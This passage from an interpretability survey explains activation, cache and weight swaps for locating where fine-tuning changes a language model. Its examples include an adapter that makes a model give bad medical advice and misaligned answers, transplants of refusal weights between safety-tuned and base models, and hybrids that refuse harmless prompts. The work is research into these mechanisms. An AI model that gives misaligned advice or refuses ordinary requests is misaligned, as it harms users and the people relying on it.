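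### Seventeen heads and a medical adapter

An exploratory experiment applied the swap to a Qwen2.5-7B chat model with an adapter that makes it give bad medical advice. The recipient was the model with the adapter, and the donor was the same model without it. The search covered 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices of 2,368 neurons each.

The search began with a shortlist of the 200 units that the adapter had changed most. Each unit then received the base model's activation on multiple-choice medical questions. The search added the best units one by one, keeping each one that improved the medical score without lowering the score on an unrelated science test too much. The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

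A language model then rated written answers to 36 new questions, with the source of each answer hidden. It rated 3 answers from the fine-tuned model as safe, 27 after the swap and 30 from the base model, so the swap recovered 89% of the difference between the two models. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1. A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B with 14 units raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base model, a recovery of 76%.

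On the multiple-choice questions, the 17 selected heads improved the safety score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But the heads also raised the science test score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the medical improvement may be a general shift in how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

The adapter was reportedly on an MLP matrix, the one that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. If so, the 17 heads had identical weights in both models, and their outputs differed only because the changed MLPs had altered their input. The bad advice would then start in the MLPs and depend on unchanged heads to reach the answer.

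But this doesn't quite match the description of the search. If the adapter had changed that matrix in every layer, all 224 MLP slices would have ranked above every head, and a shortlist of 200 would have contained no heads. Either the adapter covered only some layers, or it also changed attention, or the shortlist worked differently from its description. Until that is clear, the experiment is stronger evidence that these heads are necessary for most of the bad advice than that training left them unchanged.

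The experiment also didn't include the reverse swap, from the fine-tuned heads into the base model, so it doesn't show whether the heads are sufficient for the behaviour. The absence of MLP slices from the final set doesn't show that the MLPs opposed the behaviour or had no part in it, because the search selected units whose replacement made answers safer and kept only enough of them to reach a stopping point.

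### Swapping what later tokens can read

The swaps so far differ mainly in which components they replace, but a swap can also separate the model's processing of the prompt from its generation of the answer. In each layer, attention reads each earlier token through two vectors: a key, which determines how much attention the token receives, and a value, which holds the content it passes on. Models store these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

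Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged this cache between three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and their LoRA fine-tunes, in both directions. They trained 12 behaviours into each model and tested each behaviour on 43 to 150 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt. The results fall into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
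|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the base model** | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, writing in lowercase, endorsing users' false claims, most misaligned answers | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misaligned answers in the Qwen models when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Extracting data records, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

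Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache mostly transferred habits and attitudes, but mostly did not transfer skills. For example, the base Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers, but after training on bad medical advice it gave them 7.2% of the time. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, or 67% of the fine-tuned model's rate.

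When fine-tuned models parsed sentences with the base model's cache throughout, between 17% and 41% of their answers collapsed into repetition. Part of the drop in their parsing score therefore came from damaged output, so the drop is weak evidence that the skill itself depends on the cache.

The learning rate mattered much more when the fine-tuned model received the base model's cache than when the base model received the fine-tuned cache. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002. At every rate, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. Giving the base cache to the fine-tuned model removed the German entirely at rates up to 0.00001, but 64% of answers stayed German at 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. At these higher rates, the fine-tuned cache was still sufficient to produce German answers but no longer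 necessary, presumably because stronger training also changed how the model writes its answers.

Fine-tuning all the weights at a high learning rate weakened the cache's role further. One such model answered almost entirely in German, but when the base model was given its cache, only 21% of the base model's answers were in German. A result from a LoRA adapter may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning, even for the same behaviour in the same model.

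Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time and compared the resulting predictions with those of the two original models. The predictions changed sharply at a few tokens, mainly in the system prompt, in the fixed markers between the user's message and the answer, and at the end of the prompt. The user's own words mostly made little difference. The influential tokens are the same in every training example, which may make them easy places to store a behaviour that should always apply.

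None of this separates attention's contribution from that of the MLPs. A layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so opposing attention and MLP blocks in earlier layers could both have contributed to the keys and values at an influential token.

### Where a swap works and where training changed the model

An activation depends on all the computation upstream of it, so a swap can succeed far from the weights that training changed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured where swaps succeeded and where training had changed the weights in the same models. The models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. On average, post-training made them worse at this, although simple classifiers could still distinguish the texts using the models' internal activations.

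For two models, developers had published checkpoints from each stage of training. Laubrock first combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The results suggested that the weights behind the change are in early layers. Laubrock then exchanged activations between checkpoints at selected tokens. From the middle of the network onward, copying activations transferred the change at tokens after the text, such as those of the question, but not at the text's own tokens. Below the middle, the text's tokens contributed in one of the two models.

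A second task produced a similar separation, but with the opposite effect on performance. Several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements were true, and post-training fixed this. The weights responsible for the fix were in the middle layers, and by mid-depth its effect was present in the activations at the tokens after the statement.

An activation swap halfway through either network would have located the change at the question or at the last tokens before the answer, because those tokens carry the change at that depth and replacing their activations alters the answer. But training changes weights, which the model uses at every token, and in the authorship task the weights that mattered were many layers earlier. Similarly, when swapping an attention output reverses a behaviour, training may have changed that attention block or an MLP several layers before it. Telling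 these cases apart requires swapping the weights themselves.

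## Swapping weights to find where training made the change

An activation swap copies two effects of fine-tuning at once: the change in the component's own weights and the change in the input it receives. Let f be the component's computation, W and W′ its base and fine-tuned weights, and x and x′ the inputs it receives in the base and fine-tuned models. Its output then differs between the two models by:

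f(W′, x′) − f(W, x) = [f(W′, x) − f(W, x)] + [f(W′, x′) − f(W′, x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the component's own weight change on the base model's input. The second is the component's response to upstream changes. Copying the fine-tuned activation into the base model transfers their sum, while copying the component's fine-tuned weights transfers only the first bracket.

If the bad-medical-advice adapter changed only MLP matrices, copying the weights of the 17 selected heads would have no effect, even though copying their activations worked. The MLPs would be the source of the change (the components whose new weights produce it), and the heads would be a site of it (components whose outputs carry it).

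The token positions that carry the effect of fine-tuning can change from layer to layer. In the task with negated statements, Laubrock copied activations from a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B into the base model. At layer 12, copying them at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the improvement. At layer 16, copying them at the tokens after the statement transferred 97%, and at layer 20, copying them at the last token alone transferred 89%. Hybrids with base weights in the lower layers and fine-tuned weights above showed that the decisive weight changes were in a single range, layers 9 to 16. Sensitivity was 3.20 in the fine-tuned model and 0.63 in the base model. It stayed high (3.76) when the first 8 layers had base weights, but fell to 0.38 when the first 16 did.

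### Weight patching, step by step

Sun and colleagues call the swap of a single component's weights weight patching:

1. Choose a component and identify the weights that belong to it.
2. Replace those weights in the base model with the fine-tuned ones and leave all other weights unchanged.
3. Run the base model, the fine-tuned model and the hybrid on the same input, and record the readout of each.
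4. Compute the recovery for that input with the same formula as for an activation swap, where the hybrid supplies the swapped readout, then average over inputs.

Both kinds of recovery use the same formula, so a researcher can compare them for each component. A component with high activation recovery and almost no weight recovery is probably passing on a change from upstream.

For an MLP neuron, Sun and colleagues swap all of its input and output weights. For an attention head, they swap only the query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and the output weights, which determine what it writes. In many current models, several heads share key and value weights, so replacing these would change more than one head. The head scores therefore exclude training's changes to the keys and values, which biases comparisons between heads and neurons toward the neurons.

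This study tests whether models follow instructions such as "use no commas" or "write in capital letters", which a difference between two logits measures poorly. Sun and colleagues instead take the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one middle or late layer on prompts with the instruction, subtract its stream on the same prompts without it, and average the differences. Their readout is how closely a model's stream at that layer aligns with this average direction. It measures whether the model has formed the instruction signal by that layer, not whether its answer follows the instruction.

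### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Exact weight patching requires a separate hybrid for every component. The first-order approximation estimates all the effects from the gradient of the readout in the unmodified base model:

change in readout ≈ sum, over the component's weights, of ΔW × (∂ readout / ∂W)

The gradient is how fast the readout rises as each weight increases, and ΔW is how much training changed that weight. Multiplying the two for each weight, adding up the products, and dividing by the gap between the two models' readouts gives an estimated recovery. The calculation needs the base model's gradient on actual inputs, so it can't be used to read a model's values from its weights without running the model.

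The estimate assumes the gradient stays constant from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones. For example, if a neuron has one input weight of 0.2 and one output weight of −0.1, its effect on the readout is their product, −0.02. Training adds 1 to the input weight and 0.3 to the output weight, so the product becomes 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, an increase of 0.26. The estimated change is 1 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.04, which has the wrong sign because it omits the product of the two weight changes, 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

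Sun and colleagues checked how many of the top-ranked components the exact and approximate methods had in common, averaged over six instructions:

| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for neurons, exact | Time for neurons, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
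| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the largest model, the approximation missed about half of the top neurons. Sun and colleagues use it only to shortlist neurons, which they then test with exact swaps. The overlap also doesn't measure how often the approximation gets a sign right. A search for opposing components would need to shortlist those with the most negative scores as well as the most positive, and confirm each sign with an exact swap.

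### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

On the task of writing in English capitals, activation swaps gave the highest scores to attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers. Weight swaps instead gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers.

Disabling a few of the heads that ranked highest on activations sharply reduced performance, but copying their fine-tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons that ranked highest on weights reduced performance even more, and copying in their fine-tuned weights recovered much more of it. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons are candidate sources of a signal that the heads collect and pass on.

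They also traced the inputs of the top 20 heads back to the neurons that supplied them. Weight patching had also selected 34% to 37% of these neurons on average, depending on the model. Part of that overlap results from the methods themselves, because the tracing score also multiplies ΔW by a gradient derived from the same readout.

These experiments were designed to find components that support the behaviour. When Sun and colleagues reuse the scores to merge several fine-tuned models, they set negative scores to zero, so a component whose weight change works against the instruction counts the same as one with no effect.

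### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues swapped the weights of whole block types in two pairs of models. In the first pair, the base model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the fine-tuned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which had safety training on about 15,000 examples. In the second, the base model is Llama 3.1 8B and the fine-tuned model is saferlhf_ultra_sft.

Zong and colleagues selected 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, keeping only prompts that the fine-tuned model refused and the base model answered. They then replaced either all the base model's attention weights or all its MLP weights with the fine-tuned ones, and reviewed the answers by hand. For the RealSafe pair, they repeated the test on 100 newly written prompts chosen in the same way.

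| Fine-tuned model | Prompts | Refused with attention weights | Refused with MLP weights | Refused by neither hybrid, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 | 6 |
| RealSafe | SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 | 11 |
| RealSafe | AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| RealSafe | New prompts (100) | 8 | 61 | 31 |
| saferlhf | TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| saferlhf | SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 4 | 26 |
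| saferlhf | AdvBench (30) | 0 | 17 | 13 |

The MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe refused and its base model answered, while the attention hybrid refused 2.

The last column follows from the other two counts. The complete fine-tuned model refused all 30 prompts, so if the two hybrids together account for at most 24 refusals, at least 6 depend on something that neither hybrid has alone. For saferlhf on SGXSTest, at least 26 do. Most of the effect there needs the attention and MLP changes together, unless it comes from weights that neither hybrid received, such as the embeddings or the output matrix. The MLP hybrid refused more prompts than the attention hybrid in all seven rows, but in at least six of them the two hybrids' combined refusals were fewer than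 the complete model's.

The attention and MLP contributions may simply add, even if the model refuses only when both are present. A refusal count records only whether the model refused, so it misses a push that falls just short. If a refusal takes a total push of 5, and attention supplies 2 and the MLPs supply 4, neither produces a refusal alone, but together they supply 6, which is enough.

This design also prevents the attention hybrid from showing whether the new attention weights push against refusal or do nothing. The base model answered all of these prompts, so its refusal count starts at zero and cannot fall. The attention hybrid would score zero in either case.

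A better test for opposition is to add the rest of the fine-tuned weights to the MLP hybrid, which gives the complete fine-tuned model. Refusals then rise in every row of the table, for example from 4 to 30 for saferlhf on SGXSTest and from 61 to 100 on the new prompts. If the attention changes opposed the MLP changes overall, adding them should have lowered refusals, unless the remaining weights offset the drop. These results therefore suggest that attention and the MLPs change refusals in the same direction, with the MLPs contributing more.

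The exact counts are less certain because the models sampled their answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6) and the study selected prompts on which the two models happened to differ. On a second run, the fine-tuned model would probably refuse fewer than all of these prompts, and the base model would probably refuse some. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf as a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the base model in that pair was the version without instruction tuning, the weight difference includes general instruction training as well as safety training.

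### Adding MLP layers a few at a time

To locate the refusal weights within the MLPs, Zong and colleagues ran six searches, adding fine-tuned MLP weights four layers at a time and keeping the group that gave the most refusals at each step. Each search ended when every MLP had its fine-tuned weights, after seven groups in RealSafe (28 layers) and eight in saferlhf (32 layers).

| Search | 1 group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
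|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | |
| saferlhf, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| saferlhf, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| saferlhf, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

Layers 8–11 ranked first in all six searches, but by narrow margins. In four searches, they had one more refusal than the next-best group. In the two SGXSTest searches, they tied on refusals with four other groups in RealSafe and with all seven others in saferlhf, and ranked first because their hybrid gave more safe answers that weren't refusals. On the 100 new prompts, they led by 13 refusals to 11.

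Layers 8–11 may be the strongest single group but still not account for most of the effect. When Zong and colleagues copied both attention and MLP weights for half of RealSafe's layers, copying the first half produced 24 refusals on the 100 new prompts, and copying the second half produced 44. In saferlhf, the first half did better than the second on two benchmarks and tied on the third.

Refusals dropped at some step in five of the six searches. The largest drop, from 24 to 19, came when RealSafe received its last group of fine-tuned MLPs, layers 0–3. Those layers produced two refusals when they were the only fine-tuned MLPs in the model, so they don't reduce refusals in every combination. The search on the 100 new prompts also added layers 0–3 last, and refusals fell from 64 to 61.

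The search procedure makes a drop at the end more likely. At each earlier step it keeps the highest of several noisy counts, which tends to overstate the value of the chosen group. At the last step only one group is left, so selection can't inflate its count. The drop from 24 to 19 is also uncertain. If exactly five prompts changed, all in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. A refusal can also turn into another kind of safe answer, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers.

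The saferlhf search on TwinPrompt gives clearer evidence that the effects of MLP groups depend on one another. After four groups had been swapped, the hybrid refused 12 prompts, and swapping any one of the remaining four at the fifth step lowered that to 11 or fewer. Layers 20–23 were among those four, but when they were swapped at the eighth and last step, they raised refusals from 12 to 21. On AdvBench, the eight saferlhf groups produced one refusal in total when swapped individually and 17 when swapped together.

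So MLP changes at different depths strongly reinforce one another in some combinations and may conflict in others. All the searches used the base model's attention weights, so a falling count cannot come from a conflict between new attention weights and new MLP weights.

### A case where attention and the MLPs share the work

Laubrock swapped attention and MLP weights separately in Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, and tested how well it told AI-written texts from human ones. The measure was sensitivity (d′), which is 0 at chance, positive if the model rates AI texts as more AI-like than human ones, and negative if it does the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, lowered d′ from +0.43 to −0.04 on summaries of textbook chapters.

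The swap put base weights back into the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers:

| Base weights restored in the first 8 layers | d′ | Gain over the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | |
| Attention only | +0.17 | 0.21 |
| MLP only | +0.18 | 0.22 |
| Both | +0.59 | 0.63 |

Restoring either block type alone improved the model's judgement by about the same amount, so fine-tuning had pushed both toward worse judgement, and neither dominated. The separate gains add up to 0.43, but restoring both together gave 0.63. The extra 0.20 is the interaction, and it suggests that restoring one block type reinforces the effect of restoring the other.

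The evidence that both swaps move the score in the same direction is stronger than the evidence for an extra gain from combining them. With both restored, the hybrid scored above the base model, but the 95% confidence interval for its score, 0.41 to 0.80, includes the base model's +0.43. If the hybrid's true score were +0.43, the joint gain would be 0.47, barely more than the sum of the separate gains. The joint swap also included the embedding, although swapping the embedding alone changed d′ by no more than 0.12 in Laubrock's checks.

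The refusal transplants and the Apertus swaps both pool many layers, so neither shows whether the attention block and the MLP within a single layer push in the same direction.

### When a hybrid is unreliable

A weight swap produces a hybrid model whose parts were not trained to work together. Fine-tuned attention adapted to the outputs of fine-tuned MLPs, so in a hybrid it may receive inputs unlike those in its training. The hybrid's behaviour can then reflect this mismatch more than the change being studied.

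Swapping weights can mislead because a hybrid can score outside the range of the two models it came from. When Apertus's first 8 layers had fine-tuned weights and the rest had base weights, d′ was −0.50, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. This hybrid also gave the two permitted answer words a combined probability of only 0.39, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one. With fine-tuned weights in only the first layer, d′ was +0.73, better than either original model. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and 6 from Apertus and 4 from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range of their original models.

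Laubrock checked whether the swaps were simply breaking the models. All the hybrids produced fluent text, and replacing none or all of the layers closely reproduced the original scores. Fine-tuning had barely affected the models' judgements of statements about diverse facts, and on this control task only 1 of 28 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of its two source models. But the models scored far above chance on that task and near chance on authorship judgements, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that the right control would be a near-chance task that fine-tuning had not affected, but did not run one.

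Zong and colleagues report no comparable control for the refusal hybrids, and some of their results are erratic. On AdvBench, RealSafe's layer 8 MLP produced 6 refusals and its layer 9 MLP produced 5 when each was used alone, but the two together produced 2. On SGXSTest, the layer 8 MLP alone produced 5 refusals, but the layer 8 and layer 10 MLPs together produced none. These drops could come from conflict between neighbouring MLPs, a mismatch between old and new weights, or random variation in the sampled answers. Repeated runs of each hybrid would measure the random variation, and a control task would help detect a mismatch.

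Swapping in both directions gives another check. On short chat messages, putting base weights into the fine-tuned Apertus model's first 8 layers roughly restored the base model's judgement. Putting fine-tuned weights into the base model's first 8 layers did not reproduce the fine-tuned model's judgement; that took 16 layers. The first swap alone would have suggested that the change was entirely in those first 8 layers.

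## Swapping attention and MLP together to test for conflict and find which prevails

Swapping only the attention block or only the MLP shows the effect of changing one while the other stays the same. In the fine-tuned model, however, both have changed. Testing for conflict within one layer therefore requires the two separate swaps, the joint swap, and the unmodified model for comparison.

### Four runs of one layer

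Suppose a researcher suspects a conflict in layer 20. The base model processes a prompt up to that layer, which gives the incoming stream x. The researcher feeds x to both versions of the layer and records what they write: a and m for the base attention and MLP, a′ and m′ for the fine-tuned ones. The base model's later layers then finish the computation from each of four streams:

| Condition | Stream after the layer | Readout v |
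|---|---|---|
| Neither | x + a + m | 0 |
| Attention only | x + a′ + m | −1.0 |
| MLP only | x + a + m′ | +3.0 |
| Both | x + a′ + m′ | +1.5 |

These numbers are invented. The readout is "refuse" minus "comply", measured as a change from the base model, so the layer as a whole raises it by 1.5.

Both versions of the layer receive the same x, so any difference in their outputs comes from the layer's own weights, as in weight patching. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applied the same idea to different stages of pretraining. It copied a single head's weights from a mature model into an earlier checkpoint and let the head compute from that checkpoint's own inputs. In a 410-million-parameter model, this moved the logit difference from −0.70 to +1.88, closing 68% of the gap to the mature model. In models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, it closed 35% and 41% of the gap.

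In the example, swapping the MLP alone produces 200% of the whole layer's effect (3.0 ÷ 1.5). A recovery above 100% suggests that the other part counteracts the swapped one, and here adding the new attention to the new MLP lowered the readout from +3.0 to +1.5. The percentage becomes unstable when the two parts nearly cancel. A layer with readouts of 0, −2.0, +2.1 and +0.1 would give 2,100%, so it's safer to report all four readouts.

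### Interaction, and why the order matters

If the two effects simply added, the joint swap would give −1.0 + 3.0 = +2.0. The interaction measures the departure from that sum:

interaction = v(both) − v(attention) − v(MLP) + v(neither) = 1.5 + 1.0 − 3.0 + 0 = −0.5

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same formula for a component and everything that flows around it. They prove that the interaction depends on the size of the two changes and on how curved the later computation is. Applied to the two outputs of one layer, their result is:

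interaction = (a′ − a)ᵀ H̄ (m′ − m)

H̄ is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four streams. If the later layers respond linearly in that region, H̄ is zero and the effects add exactly.

Because of the interaction, each part's effect depends on which is swapped first. Swapping attention changes the readout by −1.0 if done first and by −1.5 (from +3.0 to +1.5) if done after the MLP swap. Swapping the MLP changes it by +3.0 if done first and by +2.5 if done after the attention swap. Averaging over the two orders gives −1.25 for attention and +2.75 for the MLP, which sum to the layer's full effect of +1.5.

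These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit among players. A player's Shapley value is the average value it adds over all the groups it could join. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Neuron Shapley, a version in which the players are a network's neurons or filters. The number of possible groups doubles with each added player, but attention and one MLP have only the four combinations in the table, so their Shapley values can be calculated exactly.

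*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) warns that Shapley values mix interaction into individual shares. With two parts, each share is the part's separate effect plus half the interaction, so attention's −1.25 is its separate effect of −1.0 plus −0.25 from the interaction. The related Shapley–Taylor index separates these effects and would give −1.0 for attention, +3.0 for the MLP and −0.5 for their interaction.

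A negative interaction doesn't mean that the parts are in conflict, and parts in conflict need not interact:

| v(attention) | v(MLP) | v(both) | Interaction | Attention's effect, going first / second | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 / −1.5 | Counteraction |
| −1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.0 / −1.0 | Counteraction without interaction |
| +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 / −1.5 | Attention opposes only after the MLP has changed |
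| +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.0 / +0.3 | Overlap, no counteraction |

The top row is the running example. In the third row, the MLP alone also gives 200% of the layer's effect, even though the new attention by itself pushes the same way as the MLP. The attention-only run distinguishes the two cases.

Overlap like that in the last row occurs in real models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how post-training changes biases in language models. It swapped attention patterns (the weights that heads assign to earlier tokens) between checkpoints. In the Tulu models, swapping a middle band of layers transferred 72% of the behavioural difference in one direction, and swapping a single "writer" layer transferred 68%. Swapping both transferred 88%, so the interaction is about −0.52, even though both push the same way.

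### Is the MLP pushing back or only reacting?

In the attention-only run, the MLP's output stays frozen at m, although a real MLP would read the new attention output and change its own. A second attention swap lets the base MLP recompute. Comparing the two versions splits the MLP's effect, once the new attention is in place, into a part that its old weights already produce and a part that needs its new weights:

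v(both) − v(attention, frozen) = [v(attention, recomputed) − v(attention, frozen)] + [v(both) − v(attention, recomputed)]

The left side is 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5 in the example. The first bracket is the old MLP's reaction to the new attention output, and the second is the effect of the MLP's weight change. Three possible results of the recomputed run show the difference:

| v(attention, recomputed) | Old MLP's reaction | MLP's weight change |
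|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| +1.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

If the result is −1.0, training changed the MLP in a way that opposes attention. If it is +1.5, the old MLP already counteracts the new attention completely, and the MLP's new weights add nothing on this readout. The MLP still opposes attention in that case, but the opposition doesn't come from changes to its weights.

When only the attention matrices have adapters, as in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, the MLP weights are identical in both models. The recomputed run must then match the joint swap, so such a model is useful for testing the code. Weng and colleagues used the same logic across layers when they swapped attention and then restored the MLPs in later layers to their pre-swap outputs.

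The split holds only if both versions of the layer receive the same x. One more run can show whether the MLP's weight change has any effect without the new attention. In that run, the fine-tuned MLP computes its output from the stream containing the base attention's output. If the readout barely moves, the MLP's weight change affects it only by changing how the MLP responds to the new attention.

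### First-divergence cross-patching

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) compares earlier layers with later ones using four conditions, which pair the residual stream from either the base or the fine-tuned model with the late layers of either model. This design tests whether the changes to the late layers work on the base model's stream or need the fine-tuned model's earlier computation.

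The method gives both models the same prompt and follows their most likely next tokens until the tokens differ. The readout at that position is the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Zhou swaps the late layers once on the base model's stream and once on the fine-tuned model's stream, and subtracts the first effect from the second. This difference is the interaction between the earlier and later layers.

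For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou tested seven fine-tuned models on the same 1,400 prompts, with the late layers starting at layer 19 of 32:

| Fine-tuned model | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
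| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

A large effect doesn't imply a large interaction. On math prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the readout by 3.43 logits on the base stream and 3.28 on the model's own stream, so the interaction was close to zero.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 logits on the base stream, 31% of the 2.44 they added on the tuned stream. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was +1.68 logits, and the layers' order-averaged share, which is the mean of the two, was 1.60. The swap also made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on the base stream and 51% on the tuned stream.

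Zhou then tested one possible cause of the differences between models. Two LoRA fine-tunes learned identical answers in four formats, one from ordinary instructions and the other from invented codes such as "DAX". Compared with ordinary instructions, training on codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The interaction rose in all six paired runs but remained negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. So the way fine-tuning divides a behaviour between early and late layers can depend on what prompts that behaviour.

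The positions where two models first disagree are atypical, and the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The interaction was positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou placed the boundary between early and late layers, but its average fell from 1.67 logits with the boundary at 40% of the network's depth to 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late.

These results show that testing a change only inside the base model can greatly underestimate its effect in the fine-tuned model. They are not evidence that attention and MLPs oppose each other, because each side of the boundary contains many blocks of both types, and on average the late changes in the five pairs raised the readout on either stream.

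### A rule for conflict and dominance

A researcher can test a suspected conflict in one layer as follows:

1. Choose the layer, token positions and readout on one set of prompts, then keep them fixed.
2. On new prompts, run the four conditions inside the base model. Then run them inside the fine-tuned model, where "both" is the intact model and "neither" has the base version of that layer.
3. Calculate each part's effect when its swap goes first and when it goes second, with 95% intervals from resampling the prompts.
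4. Conclude that the parts counteract each other if attention's effects all have one sign, the MLP's all have the other, and every interval excludes zero.
5. Compare v(both) with v(neither). If the interval for the difference excludes zero, its sign shows which part dominates.

The last step works because the two shares always sum to the layer's full effect, so the effect has the same sign as the dominant part's share. In the running example, the layer's effect is +1.5, so the MLP dominates. If the sum is near zero, neither part clearly dominates, but the conflict may still be large, and swapping the whole layer would not reveal it.

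New prompts matter because a search over many layers will find some opposition by chance. If attention had no effect in any of 32 layers, an average of about 0.8 layers would still have a 95% interval entirely below zero. The resampling should keep all readouts from one prompt together, since a prompt can be easy or hard for every version of the model.

Testing in both directions is useful because an effect can change size or even sign depending on the state of the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied sentences like the one about Mary and John. Adding head 9.9's output to a run on an altered sentence raised the correct name's lead by 2.58 logits, but removing it from a run on the original sentence lowered the lead by only 0.29. For the 118 heads outside the known circuit for this task, replacing their outputs with those from the altered sentence lowered the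 lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had been replaced too. These swaps were between prompts in one model, and the heads were spread over many layers.

Even when a swap has the same sign in both directions, its effect needs to be compared with the effect of swapping other layers. In Tulu, swapping the attention patterns of three "reader" layers moved behaviour away from the donor model in both directions, by 29% and 27% of the difference between the models. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that swapping ten sets of other layers produced changes ranging from 29% away from the donor to 14% toward it, so the reader layers' effect is no larger than layers with no proposed role can produce. In OLMo, the corresponding reader-layer swap moved behaviour toward the donor by 53% and 52%.

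### When the winner changes

Whether attention or the MLP prevails depends on the prompts, token positions and readout. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the effect of the layer 35 MLP reversed depending on which answer was correct. Training can also have opposite effects on different kinds of prompts. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the data used to fine-tune models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The models improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round on chat messages. A component that carried the effects of this training would probably appear helpful on the articles and summaries but harmful on the chat messages.

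Whether attention or the feed-forward block has more effect also depends on token position. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) swapped attention and feed-forward outputs between prompts in small transformers trained on addition. At most positions, swapping attention changed the predicted digit more often than swapping feed-forward outputs did, but at the hundreds digit the reverse was true in three of the four model designs. The measure counts changed predictions regardless of direction, so it can show that the stronger block varies by position but not whether the two blocks oppose each other.

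The ratings behind the Knobe effect in the study by Raimondi and colleagues illustrate why the choice of readout matters. In Llama, fine-tuning raised the average rating by 2.56 for harmful effects and by 1.20 for beneficial ones, which widened the gap by 1.36. A block that raised both ratings by 1.20 would contribute nothing to the gap but a great deal to the ratings themselves. Attention could therefore dominate one readout and the MLP the other, even with the same weights and prompts.

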